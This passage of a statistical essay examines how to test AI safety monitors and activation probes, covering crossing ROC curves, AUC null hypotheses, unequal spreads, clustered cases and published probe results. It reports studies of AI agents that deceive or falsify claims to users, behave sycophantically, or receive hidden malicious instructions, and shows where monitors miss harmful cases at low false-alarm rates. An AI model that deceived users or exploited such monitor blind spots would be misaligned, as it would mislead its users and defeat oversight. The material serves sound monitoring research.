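for a score of x. It is ⅓ at x = 0, reaches 1 at about ±1.57, and is 18 at ±3. A score of −3 is therefore just as strong a sign of harm as a score of 3, but the monitor ranks it near the bottom.

Because the likelihood ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve, A's curve first flattens and then bends upwards, so it isn't concave. Gneiting and Vogel prove that a ROC curve is concave exactly when the likelihood ratio, or equivalently the probability of harm, never falls as the score rises. Machine learning researchers often call concave ROC curves "convex", and medical researchers call them "proper".

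A ROC curve that crosses the diagonal can't be concave, but a non-concave curve can stay above the diagonal. Even then, the monitor ranks some cases above others that are more likely to be harmful. Baddeley and colleagues advise against setting a simple threshold when the curve is neither concave nor convex. Gneiting and Vogel quote a stronger opinion from medical researchers, that direct use of such a score "must be considered irrational". For monitor A this seems too harsh, because a high threshold still detects a useful share of the harmful cases, though fewer than another rule based on the same score could detect.

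Ranking the cases by |x|, the distance from zero, orders them by likelihood ratio. The new AUC is the probability that a random harmful case is farther from zero than a random benign one. The harmful score can be written as 3Z₁ and the benign score as Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables, so the harmful case is farther from zero if |Z₂| < 3|Z₁|. The point (|Z₁|, |Z₂|) is equally likely to lie in any direction between the two axes, and the condition covers 71.6° of that 90° range. The AUC therefore rises from 0.5 to 71.6/90 = 0.795, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% rises from 22% to 39%.

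For monitor B we would reverse the order and rank cases by how close their scores are to zero. The AUC would again be 0.795, but the TPR at an FPR of 1% would be 3%. The likelihood ratio for B is never higher than 3, so no set of scores that contains 1% of the benign cases can contain more than 3% of the harmful ones. Rescoring uses all the information about harm in B's scores, but it still catches too few harmful cases for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms.

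A common repair, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, never reverses the order of two cases. It works from the lowest score up, merging neighbouring groups whenever the lower group has a larger share of harmful cases. In the opening example, the shares at scores 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10 are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The algorithm merges the six lowest scores into one tied group with a harmful share of ⅓, which raises the AUC to 0.75. Ranking by distance from 5.5 would raise it to 1. For monitor A, pooling ties all the scores below about 1.34, so a score of −3 no longer ranks below a score of 0, but pooling can't rank it above 0. The resulting AUC is only 0.63.

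*Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* (Glehr, Riquelme and colleagues, 2024) proposes discarding the part of the scale where a score is uninformative. In one simulation, 20% of the positive cases and 2% of the negative ones came from a high-scoring distribution, and the rest came from a lower one. The method set a cutoff and declared every case below it unclassifiable. Among the cases above the cutoff, the score had an AUC of 0.69. The method identifies the range in which the score is worth using, but it doesn't help with harmful cases below the cutoff.

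Any of these repairs can make random scores appear to separate the groups. With four harmful and four benign cases there are 70 possible labellings, and ranking by distance from the centre separates the groups perfectly in one of them. But an analyst might also have accepted harmful scores that were all high, all low or all in the middle, which raises the total to 4 of 70, or 5.7%. Pooling has a similar bias, because the pooled curve never goes below the diagonal, so its AUC is at least 0.5 even with random labels. The analyst should choose the new ranking on one set of cases and test it on another. Glehr and colleagues use a permutation test for the best cutoff.

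A dent in a ROC curve, where the curve is not concave, should be smoothed out only if it is noise. Tcheuko and Samuelson (2013), in *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model*, examined radiologists' ratings, from 1 to 10, of suspicious spots on mammograms. Some of the sample curves had dents. The article attributes these to small samples, because a radiologist has no reason to give malignant spots the lowest ratings and could always do as well as chance by guessing. It therefore recommends pooling ratings to remove the dents. This argument is reasonable for radiologists but weaker for probes. A probe calculates a weighted sum and cannot choose to guess, so it may well give its lowest scores to harmful requests that are unlike anything in its training data. A dent in a probe's curve therefore needs to be checked with more test cases before anyone dismisses it as noise.

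### Information, order and a usable threshold

Saying that a monitor "works" can mean any of three things. The first is that its score carries information about harm, which is true whenever F and G differ. The second is that the score tends to rank harmful cases above benign ones, which means the AUC is above 0.5. The third is that some threshold catches enough harmful cases while keeping false alarms within the operator's limit.

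The second and third claims each imply the first, at least if "enough" means a TPR above the FPR, but they don't imply each other. At an FPR of 1%, monitor A has a threshold that an operator might find useful, but its AUC is 0.5. Monitor C ranks harmful cases higher on average but has no such threshold. Monitor B's scores carry information but support neither the second claim nor the third. Establishing the third claim from data also requires a certified threshold of the kind Gao calculates.

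A low AUC can hide good detection even when the distributions don't cross, as Carlini and colleagues' imagined attack showed. Glehr and colleagues describe a hypothetical disease marker whose mean is four standard deviations higher in 10% of patients and unchanged in the rest. Its AUC is 0.55, yet at an FPR of 1% it identifies about 10% of patients. *Capturing biomarkers associated with Alzheimer disease subtypes using data distribution characteristics* notes that even a perfect marker for one subtype can't have a TPR above that subtype's share of the patients. Researchers who screen markers by AUC may therefore discard such a marker. A probe that recognizes only one kind of cyberattack would have the same problem, though it might be a good addition to a set of monitors.

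Even when the AUC is high, whether a threshold is usable also depends on how common harm is. In *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence*, Al Labadi, Evans and Liang (2021) construct a test with an AUC of 0.99 for a disease that affects 1% of people. Its ROC curve is concave, and its highest likelihood ratio is 99. Since healthy people outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1, even the highest possible score means only a 50% chance of disease. No threshold makes fewer total errors than declaring everyone healthy, a rule the authors call useless. An operator who considers a missed attack worse than a false alarm would still want to use such a test, because it has a TPR of 63% at an FPR of 1%.

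### Tests that can detect a crossing

The Mann-Whitney test cannot detect the pattern in the opening example. U is exactly in the middle of its range, so the two-sided p-value is 1, and it would still be 1 in a larger sample with the same pattern. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect the pattern, since the ROC curve's largest gap from the diagonal is 0.5, but eight cases are too few. With eight cases, 54 of the 70 possible labellings have a gap at least that large (p = 0.77). With 20 cases of each kind in the same pattern (ten harmful cases at each end and all the benign ones between them), the p-value is 0.012.

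Rejecting the null in this test shows that the distributions differ, but not that they cross, because an ordinary shift in the scores also produces a gap. To show that they cross, we need evidence that the curve goes above the diagonal somewhere and below it somewhere else, which two one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests can provide. The first uses the largest gap above the diagonal to test the null hypothesis that TPR ≤ FPR at every threshold, meaning that benign scores dominate harmful ones or the two distributions are equal. The second uses the largest gap below the diagonal to test the null hypothesis that TPR ≥ FPR at every threshold. If both tests reject at the 5% level, we can conclude that the distributions cross. The chance of concluding this wrongly is at most 5%, because if the distributions don't cross, at least one null is true and we would have to reject it. With 20 cases of each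 kind, both p-values are 0.006.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a rejection establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov | F = G | The TPR and FPR differ at some threshold |
| One-sided, gap above the diagonal | TPR ≤ FPR at every threshold | The TPR exceeds the FPR at some threshold |
| One-sided, gap below the diagonal | TPR ≥ FPR at every threshold | The FPR exceeds the TPR at some threshold |
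| Both one-sided tests | At least one group dominates | The distributions cross |

None of these rejections shows that a monitor has a usable threshold. The largest gap above the diagonal, which medical researchers call the Youden criterion, may occur at an FPR that no operator would accept. Monitor C's largest gap is 0.43, which is a strong result, but it occurs at an FPR of 50%.

When harmful scores are more spread out than benign ones, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic captures only part of the difference. Monitor A's ROC curve reaches 0.24 above the diagonal and 0.24 below it, because the excess harmful cases are split between the top and bottom of the scale. In total, 48% of the area under each density curve lies outside the overlap. *How do my distributions differ?* bases a permutation test on this non-overlapping area. In its simulations, averaged over many kinds of difference, this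 test had good power from about 50 observations and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test from about 100, while the Mann-Whitney test never reached adequate power.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the Mann-Whitney test. The article states the test's null hypothesis as P(X₁ > X₂) = 0.5 but treats it as true only when the distributions are identical. Two of the article's scenarios compare normal distributions with equal means and unequal standard deviations, and one of these matches monitor A exactly. In both scenarios P(X₁ > X₂) is 0.5, so failing to reject the stated null hypothesis is correct and doesn't show a lack of power.

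A developer would most like to establish that harmful scores dominate benign ones, since that would rule out a harmful crossing at any threshold. No useful test can do this. Del Barrio and colleagues explain that if the null hypothesis is that dominance fails, the most powerful 5% test ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time. This is because a change too small to detect can break dominance. Suppose harmful scores do dominate, and then one benign case in a billion moves above every harmful score. Dominance now fails, but samples of ordinary size will almost certainly look the same as before. Since the test must rarely reject after the change, it must also rarely reject before it, when dominance holds.

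Researchers have two ways around this, neither fully satisfactory. They can test F = G and assume that dominance is the only alternative, but that assumption is itself in doubt. Or they can make dominance the null hypothesis, as the one-sided test in the table's third row does. A failure to reject then shows only that there isn't enough evidence against dominance, although del Barrio and colleagues note that some economists have wrongly read it as proof that incomes improved.

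### Measuring the departure from dominance

Del Barrio and colleagues suggest estimating how far the distributions are from dominance and testing whether that distance is small. They compare three measures of it, each based on a familiar statistic. The values below are for monitor C and the claim that harmful scores dominate.

- The Galton measure is 23%. It matches each benign quantile with the same harmful quantile and counts how often the benign one is higher. For C, this happens in the top 23% of the scale.
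- The Mann-Whitney measure is 32%, the probability that a random benign case outscores a random harmful one. It is 1 − AUC.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure is 10%, the largest gap below the diagonal. If we removed the highest-scoring 10% of benign cases and the lowest-scoring 10% of harmful ones, the remaining harmful scores would dominate the remaining benign ones.

Francis Galton used the first measure in 1876 to answer a question from Charles Darwin about two samples of 15. He sorted each sample, compared them rank by rank, and found only two reversals. This seemed convincing, but mathematicians later proved that if the distributions are equal, every number of reversals from 0 to 15 is equally likely, so the p-value is 3/16, or 0.19.

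The first and third measures are zero whenever dominance holds. The Mann-Whitney measure can be nonzero even then, so it is a poor guide to whether two distributions cross. With the Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure, a developer could test the null hypothesis that the departure is at least 5%. Rejecting it would establish that harmful scores dominate once we set aside some portion of each group, less than 5%. This testable version of dominance would be enough for many scientific comparisons.

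The largest gap between the ROC curve and the diagonal isn't enough to assess a monitor that has to work at a low FPR. If the highest-scoring 1% of benign cases score above every harmful case, the monitor catches no harmful cases at an FPR of 1%, but the largest gap can be as small as 0.01. This measure treats a gap at a low FPR the same as a gap anywhere else on the curve. An operator who can accept an FPR of at most 1% would need to test the TPR at that FPR directly.

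A single measure also can't distinguish two nearly equal distributions from a clear case of dominance, since the departure from dominance is close to zero in both. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) points out that an index of relative dominance would have to stay at 1 while one distribution dominated the other by less and less, then jump to 0 when they became equal. The paper proposes a two-dimensional index. For a ROC curve, the simplest equivalent is to report the largest gap above the diagonal and the largest gap below it. These are 0.24 and 0.24 for monitor A, and 0.43 and 0.10 for monitor C.

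### Do the scores of real probes cross?

There seems to be no clearly documented case of a harm classifier or activation probe whose score distributions cross. Few evaluations report enough to show whether they do. Many different ROC curves can have the same AUC and the same TPR at one FPR, and a crossing at a low FPR would involve only a handful of benign cases.

Some published results come close. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on a small Llama model to detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy. One test used 371 role-playing scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive answer. A probe based on the difference between the two groups' average activations, applied only to the last token, had an AUC of 0.669. At an FPR of 1%, its TPR was 1.1%, or about four of the 371 deceptive answers,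 almost the same as the 1% expected from random flagging. If both groups had normally distributed scores with equal spreads, an AUC of 0.669 would imply a TPR of 4.4% at the same FPR.

A binormal model in which the honest answers' scores were about 30% more spread out than the deceptive answers' scores would match both figures. Its ROC curve would cross the diagonal at an FPR of about 0.7%, but four cases are too few to show which side of the diagonal the true curve is on. The results for sycophancy about arithmetic show the same pattern more strongly. One probe had an AUC of 0.802 but a TPR of only 1.8% at an FPR of 1%, where equal spreads would give 13%. Bajwa and Poesio report no TPR below 1% at an FPR of 1%, so their tables contain no point under the diagonal.

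They nevertheless chose the AUC as their main measure of detection, partly because they considered ranking to be what matters in monitoring. Their arithmetic test gives reason to doubt that choice. At an FPR of 1%, the probe with an AUC of 0.879 had a TPR of 20%, while another with an AUC of 0.861 had a TPR of 5%. The probes differ much more at the top of the score range than their AUCs would suggest.

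Unequal spreads are easier to find in medicine. Glehr and colleagues argue that markers of immune disease usually vary more in patients than in healthy people, whose bodies regulate them tightly. They show lopsided ROC curves from patients with advanced melanoma. Red blood cell counts, for example, predicted response to a two-drug combination with an AUC of 0.62, and the two groups had unequal spreads. The opposite pattern, seen in monitor C, also occurs. Counts of one rare type of T cell varied more in the patients who did not develop hepatitis, and the AUC was 0.69. Probe scores come from much more varied material, so they probably don't always have equal spreads either.

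### Is "no discrimination" a fair name?

The eight scores at the start of this section have an AUC of 0.5, even though no harmful score falls within the benign range. According to Baddeley and colleagues, however, people conventionally interpret an AUC near ½ as "a complete lack of discriminatory power". Textbook examples encourage this interpretation. In an exercise in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, Howard (2026) asks which score distributions would produce an AUC of 0.5, equating that value with random guessing. The solution is that the two distributions overlap perfectly, which is correct but not the only possible answer.

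*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) defines a random classifier more strictly, as one whose scores have the same distribution in both groups. This condition is the equality null, and "no discrimination" is an accurate name for it.

The name for the AUC null can be defended for monitor B but not for monitor A. If discrimination means ranking harmful cases above benign ones, scores that have to be rearranged before they are useful don't discriminate as they stand. That describes monitor B, which is nearly useless for raising alarms at low FPRs in its original order. Monitor A needs no rescoring. It discriminates in any normal sense of the word, because an ordinary threshold catches 22% of harmful cases at an FPR of 1%, flagging harmful cases 22 times as often as benign ones.

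The name is fair if there are good grounds for ruling out a crossing, because an AUC of 0.5 then implies that the distributions are equal. Without such grounds, "no average ordering" would be a better description, because the AUC shows only that harmful cases outscore benign ones as often as the reverse. A high threshold might still catch some harmful cases.

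## How much the choice of null changes the error rate

The classical Mann-Whitney test and the Brunner-Munzel test differ mainly in their standard errors. If the AUC is 0.5 but the distributions cross, the classical standard error can be too small or too large, so a nominal 5% test may reject much more or much less than 5% of the time.

### A thousand benign cases and a hundred harmful ones

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 1,000 benign cases and 100 harmful ones. Both groups have normal scores with the same mean, but the standard deviation is 1 for benign scores and 3 for harmful ones. The true AUC is 0.5. The classical standard error is

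√( 1,101 / (12 × 1,000 × 100) ) = 0.030

The actual standard error depends on Var[F(Y)], the variance of the harmful cases' placements, and Var[G(X)], which plays the same role for the benign cases. For normal scores with equal means, both have exact formulas. If s is the harmful standard deviation divided by the benign one,

Var[F(Y)] = arcsin( s²/(1 + s²) ) / 2π

Var[G(X)] = arcsin( 1/(1 + s²) ) / 2π

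The arcsine comes from the probability that one harmful score exceeds two independent benign scores. With s = 1, both variances are 1/12, as the classical test assumes. With s = 3, they are 0.178 and 0.016. The sample AUC then has a variance of about 0.178/100 + 0.016/1,000 = 0.0018 and a standard error of 0.042.

The classical two-sided 5% test rejects if the sample AUC is more than 1.96 × 0.030 = 0.059 from 0.5. That distance is only 1.40 times the actual standard error, so the test rejects about 16% of the time. A one-sided test would reject 12% of the time.

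Swapping the spreads, so that the benign scores have a standard deviation of 3 and the harmful ones 1, lowers the actual standard error to 0.018. The cutoff is then 3.2 standard errors from 0.5, and the test gives a false positive only about 0.1% of the time. But the test also loses power. If the true AUC were 0.55, the classical test would detect the difference about 30% of the time, compared with about 78% for a test with the correct standard error.

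The next table gives the classical test's rejection rate for other spreads, all with an AUC of 0.5. The last column is for large groups of equal size.

| Larger SD divided by smaller SD | 1,000 benign, 100 harmful; harmful scores vary more | 1,000 benign, 100 harmful; benign scores vary more | Equal group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1.25 | 7.5% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| 1.5 | 9.5% | 1.7% | 5.3% |
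| 2 | 12.6% | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 0.1% | 6.9% |

The test rejects too often when the smaller group has the more variable scores. Most of the uncertainty in the AUC then comes from that group, but the classical formula treats its scores as no more variable than the other group's. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help, because both standard errors shrink by the same factor. With 10,000 benign cases and 1,000 harmful ones, the rejection rate would still be 16%.

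These rejections are errors only if the null hypothesis is AUC = 0.5. If the null is F = G, they are correct, because the distributions differ, and the 16% rejection rate is rather low power. The 0.1% is worse, since the test rejects F = G less often in this case than when F = G is true.

### How wrong the classical test can be

The largest possible error follows from the shape of the ROC curve. Write R(p) for the TPR at an FPR of p. If a harmful case has score Y, then 1 − F(Y) is the FPR at which the monitor would just flag it, so R is the distribution function of 1 − F(Y). Similarly, 1 − G(X) is the TPR at a benign case's score, and it has the same distribution as R(p) for a random p between 0 and 1. Writing both variances as integrals and adding them gives, for continuous scores with an AUC of 0.5,

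Var[F(Y)] + Var[G(X)] = 1/6 + ∫₀¹ (R(p) − p)² dp

If F = G, the sum is 1/6. The integral is the average squared vertical distance between the ROC curve and the diagonal. When both groups have n cases, the variance of the sample AUC is about 1/n times the sum, so the classical variance is never too large.

The integral is at most 1/12 for a curve that never decreases and has an AUC of 0.5. It reaches 1/12 when the curve is flat at a TPR of 0.5, which happens when half of the harmful scores are below all the benign scores and the other half are above them. The actual variance is then 1.5 times the classical one, and a nominal 5% test rejects 11% of the time.

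For unequal groups, suppose there are more benign cases than harmful ones (m > n). We can rearrange the variance of the sample AUC as

( Var[F(Y)] + Var[G(X)] )/m + (1/n − 1/m) Var[F(Y)]

The sum in the first bracket is at most 1/4, and so is Var[F(Y)], because F(Y) lies between 0 and 1. The whole expression is therefore at most 1/(4n). Dividing this bound by the classical variance, which is about (m + n)/(12mn), gives 3m/(m + n), which is three times the larger group's share of all cases.

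| Larger group : smaller group | Largest ratio of actual to classical variance | Highest rejection rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 1.5 | 11% |
| 2 : 1 | 2 | 17% |
| 10 : 1 | 2.7 | 24% |
| no limit | 3 | 26% |

The last row is van Dantzig's limit. The rejection rate can also fall almost to zero, for example if a few harmful cases all score near the middle of a very large benign group.

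Equal group sizes help less here than in a comparison of means. Chung and Romano note that a permutation test based on the difference between two means has the right size in large samples if the groups are equally large, whatever their variances. This follows from the formulas that DiCiccio and colleagues give for the pooled data. Shuffling the labels has the same effect as dividing each group's variance by the other group's sample size, which makes no difference if the sizes are equal. If they are unequal, a test of means can have a much higher error rate than a test of the AUC. For the 1,000 benign and 100 harmful cases, the actual variance of the difference in means is 1/1,000 + 9/100 = 0.091, but the variance after shuffling would be about 1/100 + 9/1,000 = 0.019. The permutation test of means would reject 37% of the time, and more extreme spreads and group sizes could push the rate towards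 100%, whereas using ranks keeps the rate for the AUC below about 26%.

### Simulations with small samples

These calculations rely on the normal approximation, which might fail with few cases. Nowak and colleagues checked smaller samples by simulation. They drew normal scores with equal means and a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 1, 3 or 5 in the other. Group sizes ranged from 7 to 75, and they simulated each combination 100,000 times. The table gives rejection rates for two-sided 5% tests. The Brunner-Munzel test uses the adjusted degrees of freedom that worked best in the study.

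| Cases with SD 1 | Cases with larger SD | Larger SD | Mann-Whitney | Brunner-Munzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15 | 5 | 17.4% | 5.0% |
| 75 | 15 | 3 | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| 30 | 30 | 3 | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| 15 | 75 | 3 | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| 15 | 75 | 5 | 0.4% | 5.0% |

The variance formula predicts 17.1% for the top row and 0.4% for the bottom row, so the approximation is already good with 15 cases in the smaller group. Across all combinations, the Brunner-Munzel test rejected between 3.5% and 5.3% of the time. It rejected least often with seven cases in each group and a standard deviation of 5 in one group, where the Mann-Whitney test rejected 8.8% of the time.

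Nowak and colleagues also tried the studentized permutation test on some of these combinations. With the Brunner-Munzel standard error, it rejected between 4.3% and 6.4% of the time. The rate was highest when the group of seven had more variable scores than the group of ten. Studentizing therefore removes most of the distortion even in small samples, although the t-distribution was slightly more accurate in these simulations.

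### Coarse scores and ties

Many language-model graders use only a few grades, so a large share of cases tie, which reduces the variance of the sample AUC. The tie-corrected classical variance is the sample variance of all the ranks, with tied cases sharing their average rank, divided by mn(m + n). If a grader uses five grades equally often, the variance is 4% lower than without ties. The correction matters much more if most cases get the same grade. If a grader gives 0 to 90% of cases and a different score to each of the rest, the variance falls by 73%, and a program that ignored ties would use a standard error almost twice as large as it should be.

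This correction doesn't solve the problem of unequal spreads unless the score has only two values, which makes the two nulls the same. With three grades, the AUC can be 0.5 even though the distributions differ, for example when every benign case gets the middle grade and the harmful cases are split evenly between the lowest and highest grades.

Nowak and colleagues simulated scores with five categories. In one scenario, one group's scores clustered around the middle categories, the other's were spread almost evenly, and the AUC was 0.5. With 75 clustered and 15 spread-out scores, the tie-corrected Mann-Whitney test rejected 12.1% of the time. With the sizes reversed it rejected 1.2% of the time, and with 30 of each, 5.8%. The Brunner-Munzel test rejected 5.1% of the time in all three cases. A grader with five grades can therefore distort the Mann-Whitney test's error rate almost as much as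 a continuous score can.

Coarse scores make permutation tests reject too rarely when samples are very small. With seven cases in each group and equal distributions, the studentized permutation test rejected 2.4% of the time for coarse scores, compared with 4.9% for continuous scores. With coarse scores, so many labellings give the same statistic that the test can't get close to a 5% rejection rate. With 30 cases in each group, the rate for coarse scores rose to 4.9%.

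### Large samples

In another simulation study, *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* (Fagerland, 2012), the Mann-Whitney test rejected more often as samples grew, which can at first seem to show that the test gets worse. Fagerland drew two groups of equal size from skewed distributions with the same mean and median but standard deviations that differed by 5% to 50%. Averaged over all the gamma distributions, the Mann-Whitney rejection rate rose from 9.5% with ten cases per group to 75% with 1,000. With 1,000 cases per group, strong skewness and standard deviations that differed by only 10%, the test rejected 99% of the time for gamma distributions and 28% for lognormal ones, while Welch's t-test for equal means rejected about 5% of the time for both.

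In the two examples, the true probability that a score from one group exceeds a score from the other was 0.56 and 0.52, so these high rates are correct detections of AUCs different from 0.5, as Fagerland points out. The test's power rose with sample size, as it should. When the true AUC is 0.5, the false positive rate doesn't grow in this way, and with groups of equal size it can't exceed about 11% in large samples. A simulated rejection rate of 75% is therefore a sign that the AUC isn't 0.5. Fagerland left the Brunner-Munzel test out of the study partly because it performs similarly, and the two tests' standard errors are almost the same when the groups are equal in size and differ slightly in spread.

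Fagerland recommends t-tests for large studies that aim to compare means. This advice suits medical measurements better than monitor scores, because the mean of a score depends on its scale. If two groups of probe scores have equal means, applying the logistic function can make the means differ, but it doesn't change the AUC. Fagerland's results are still a useful warning about large evaluations, where an AUC of 0.52 can be highly significant even though the monitor is nearly useless.

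### Cases that are not independent

Neither test is valid if the cases are not independent. Safety datasets often contain several prompts written from one template, or several steps from one run of an agent. Suppose again that there are 1,000 benign cases and 100 harmful ones, but this time the score is unrelated to harm and F = G. The harmful cases are five versions each of 20 templates, and the placements of two versions of the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language model evaluation, gives the factor by which the variance grows. For clusters of k cases with correlation ρ, it is

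1 + ρ(k − 1)

Here the harmful cases contribute 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 times as much variance as the formula for independent cases gives. The standard error of the AUC rises from 0.030 to 0.051, and the classical test rejects about 24% of the time. With ten templates and ten versions of each, it would reject about 38% of the time. The Brunner-Munzel test would do little better, because it also treats the 100 harmful cases as independent. Unequal spreads can raise the rejection rate to at most 26%, but clustering can raise it toward 100% as the clusters of similar cases get larger.

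Correlations of this size are realistic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors for the accuracy of Anthropic's models with and without a correction for clusters. On MGSM, which has 250 math questions, each in ten languages, the corrected standard error was 1.88 times the uncorrected one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a question. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05. At that ratio, a nominal 5% test that ignores clustering would reject a true null about half the time. The ratio was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so the effect of clustering has to be measured for each dataset.

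Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, tested confidence intervals for the AUC in simulations based on a blood test for a pig virus. Each dataset had six measurements from each of 100 animals. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true AUC 95% of the time. When an animal's measurements were nearly identical and all had the same infection status, intervals that treated the 600 measurements as independent contained the true AUC only 55% to 57% of the time, close to the 58% that Kish's formula implies. With a correlation of 0.45, they contained it about 75% of the time.

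Pang and colleagues recommend resampling whole clusters:

1. List the clusters, such as templates, agent runs or conversations.
2. Draw the same number of clusters at random with replacement, keeping every case in each cluster drawn. A cluster drawn twice counts twice.
3. Calculate the AUC of the resulting dataset.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the AUCs is the confidence interval, and the two-sided test rejects AUC = 0.5 if the interval excludes 0.5.

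In the simulations, these intervals contained the true AUC about 94% of the time whether the correlation was weak or strong. The method does not assume that F = G, so it also handles unequal spreads. A variant that also resamples the cases within each cluster gave intervals that were too wide when the correlation was weak, containing the true AUC 99% of the time. Pang and colleagues note that the popular pROC software resamples individual cases, which is valid only if they are independent. The evaluation library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters.

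According to *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data*, Nancy Obuchowski extended DeLong's variance estimator, which is the same as Brunner and Munzel's, to clustered data. In large samples, the extended estimator subtracts the AUC from each placement, divides the result by the number of cases in the same group (harmful or benign), adds up the results within each cluster, and sums the squares of the cluster totals. If every cluster contains one case, this gives the usual variance.

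Clustering can also make the AUC more precise. Suppose one agent run contains both a harmful and a benign step, and something about the run raises both scores. The harmful step's placement goes up and the benign step's goes down, so they partly cancel in the cluster total. Pang and colleagues' results show this effect. When every infected animal also had an uninfected measurement, the intervals that ignored clusters contained the true AUC 63% to 65% of the time instead of 55% to 57%.

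The smaller group usually contributes most of the uncertainty in an AUC. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested probes for malicious instructions hidden in an AI agent's input. The test set had about 200 clean steps and 20 attacked ones, from 20 runs with one attack each. For instructions hidden in a tool's output, resampling whole runs gave an AUC of 0.77 with an interval from 0.63 to 0.90. An approximate formula for independent cases gives almost the same interval, 0.65 to 0.90. The clean steps were clustered, but this made little difference because most of the uncertainty came from the 20 attacked steps, each from a different run.

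### Too few clusters, and more than one AUC

Resampling doesn't work well with very few clusters, because it's hard to estimate how much templates vary from only a handful of them. *GYROval* reports that nominal 5% tests based on 11 to 20 clusters reject 8% to 12% of the time, and cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that standard clustered intervals fail in small evaluations, and that a Bayesian model of the clusters did better.

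It is safer to reduce each cluster to one score, such as its median, and run an exact permutation test on those scores. Du, Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *ULV*, compared this approach with the common practice in biology of applying the rank-sum test to thousands of cells from a few patients. Treating the cells as independent produced far too many false positives. Testing one value per patient kept the false positive rate below the nominal level but had little power. With five patients in each group, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004.

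When cases are clustered, a developer also has to choose which AUC to test. Liu and Harrar (2022), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Effects for Clustered Data*, give an example in which scores depend on cluster size. In one group, clusters of two cases have a mean score of −5 and clusters of five have a mean of 2. In the other group, the means are 5 and −2. The AUC is 0.74 if every cluster counts equally and 0.48 if every case does. The same could happen in a safety evaluation if long agent runs tend to get different scores from short ones. A developer who cares about whole runs should give each run equal weight.

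Baseline scores may also differ between clusters. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (Dowding and Haufe, 2017) simulated four people whose measurements differed clearly between two conditions, but whose baselines varied much more. The difference was significant for each person separately but not in the pooled data (p = 0.29). Under their settings, the AUC is about 0.76 within one person and 0.54 across a large population. Dowding and Haufe suggest calculating the AUC for each person and averaging the results. That would show whether a probe responds to harm within a given kind of task. But if a monitor uses one threshold for all tasks, the different baselines affect its accuracy, so its operator needs the pooled AUC.

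The choice of null still matters after a test accounts for clusters. Liu and Harrar simulated a rank test of F = G that does so. As the difference in spread between the two groups grew, the test's rejection rate rose from about 5% to as much as 12%, although the AUC was still 0.5. Rejection rates for tests designed for AUC = 0.5 stayed much closer to 5%.

### When the choice of null matters

The choice of null greatly affects the error rate only when the spreads and group sizes are both unequal. With equal group sizes, even a threefold difference in spread raises the rejection rate only to 7%, and with equal spreads the group sizes make no difference in large samples. False positives are most likely in a safety evaluation with many benign cases and a few very varied harmful ones.

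Even when harmful scores are much more spread out than benign ones, most conclusions would stay the same. With 1,000 benign cases, 100 harmful ones and harmful scores three times as spread out, an AUC must reach about 0.56 to be significantly above 0.5 under the classical test, and about 0.58 under a test with the correct standard error. A probe with an AUC of 0.80 easily passes both. The gap is wider in small evaluations. With 75 benign cases, 15 harmful ones and a fivefold difference in spread, the cutoffs are about 0.66 and 0.73, and a published AUC could plausibly fall between them.

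When F = G, the Brunner-Munzel test's false positive rate stays close to 5%, and its standard error is almost the same as the classical one in large samples. A developer who wants to make a claim about the AUC therefore has little reason to use the classical standard error. Finding the independent units in the data takes more work but can matter more. In the example with 20 templates, ignoring the clusters raised the false positive rate to 24%, compared with 16% for a threefold difference in spread.

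## Which null published probe evaluations need

Probe studies usually report an AUC without naming a null hypothesis, so readers must work out whether the conclusion is about information, ranking or alarms, and which null it depends on.

### AUCs far above 0.5

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) put AI agents under pressure in simulated email, shopping and payment tasks. A language model judged whether each agent had deceived its user. The researchers trained a linear probe to detect falsification, an explicit false claim that the record of the agent's actions contradicts. The probe uses the activations of a separate model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processes a run's transcript. The run's score is the highest score the probe gives to any token. The AUC was 0.979 on runs by Google's Gemini models, 37 with falsification and 295 without.

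We can reject both nulls even though the results table gives no confidence interval. If the true AUC were 0.5, the variance of the sample AUC would be at most 1/(4 × 37), so its standard error would be at most 0.082. The observed AUC is therefore at least 5.8 standard errors above 0.5. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and were not used to train the probe.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a detectable signal of falsification, and the AUC supports this under either null. They also warn that a high AUC doesn't ensure high sensitivity at a low false positive rate (FPR). The probe detected 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%, exact 95% interval 8% to 35%) at an FPR of 1%, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%.

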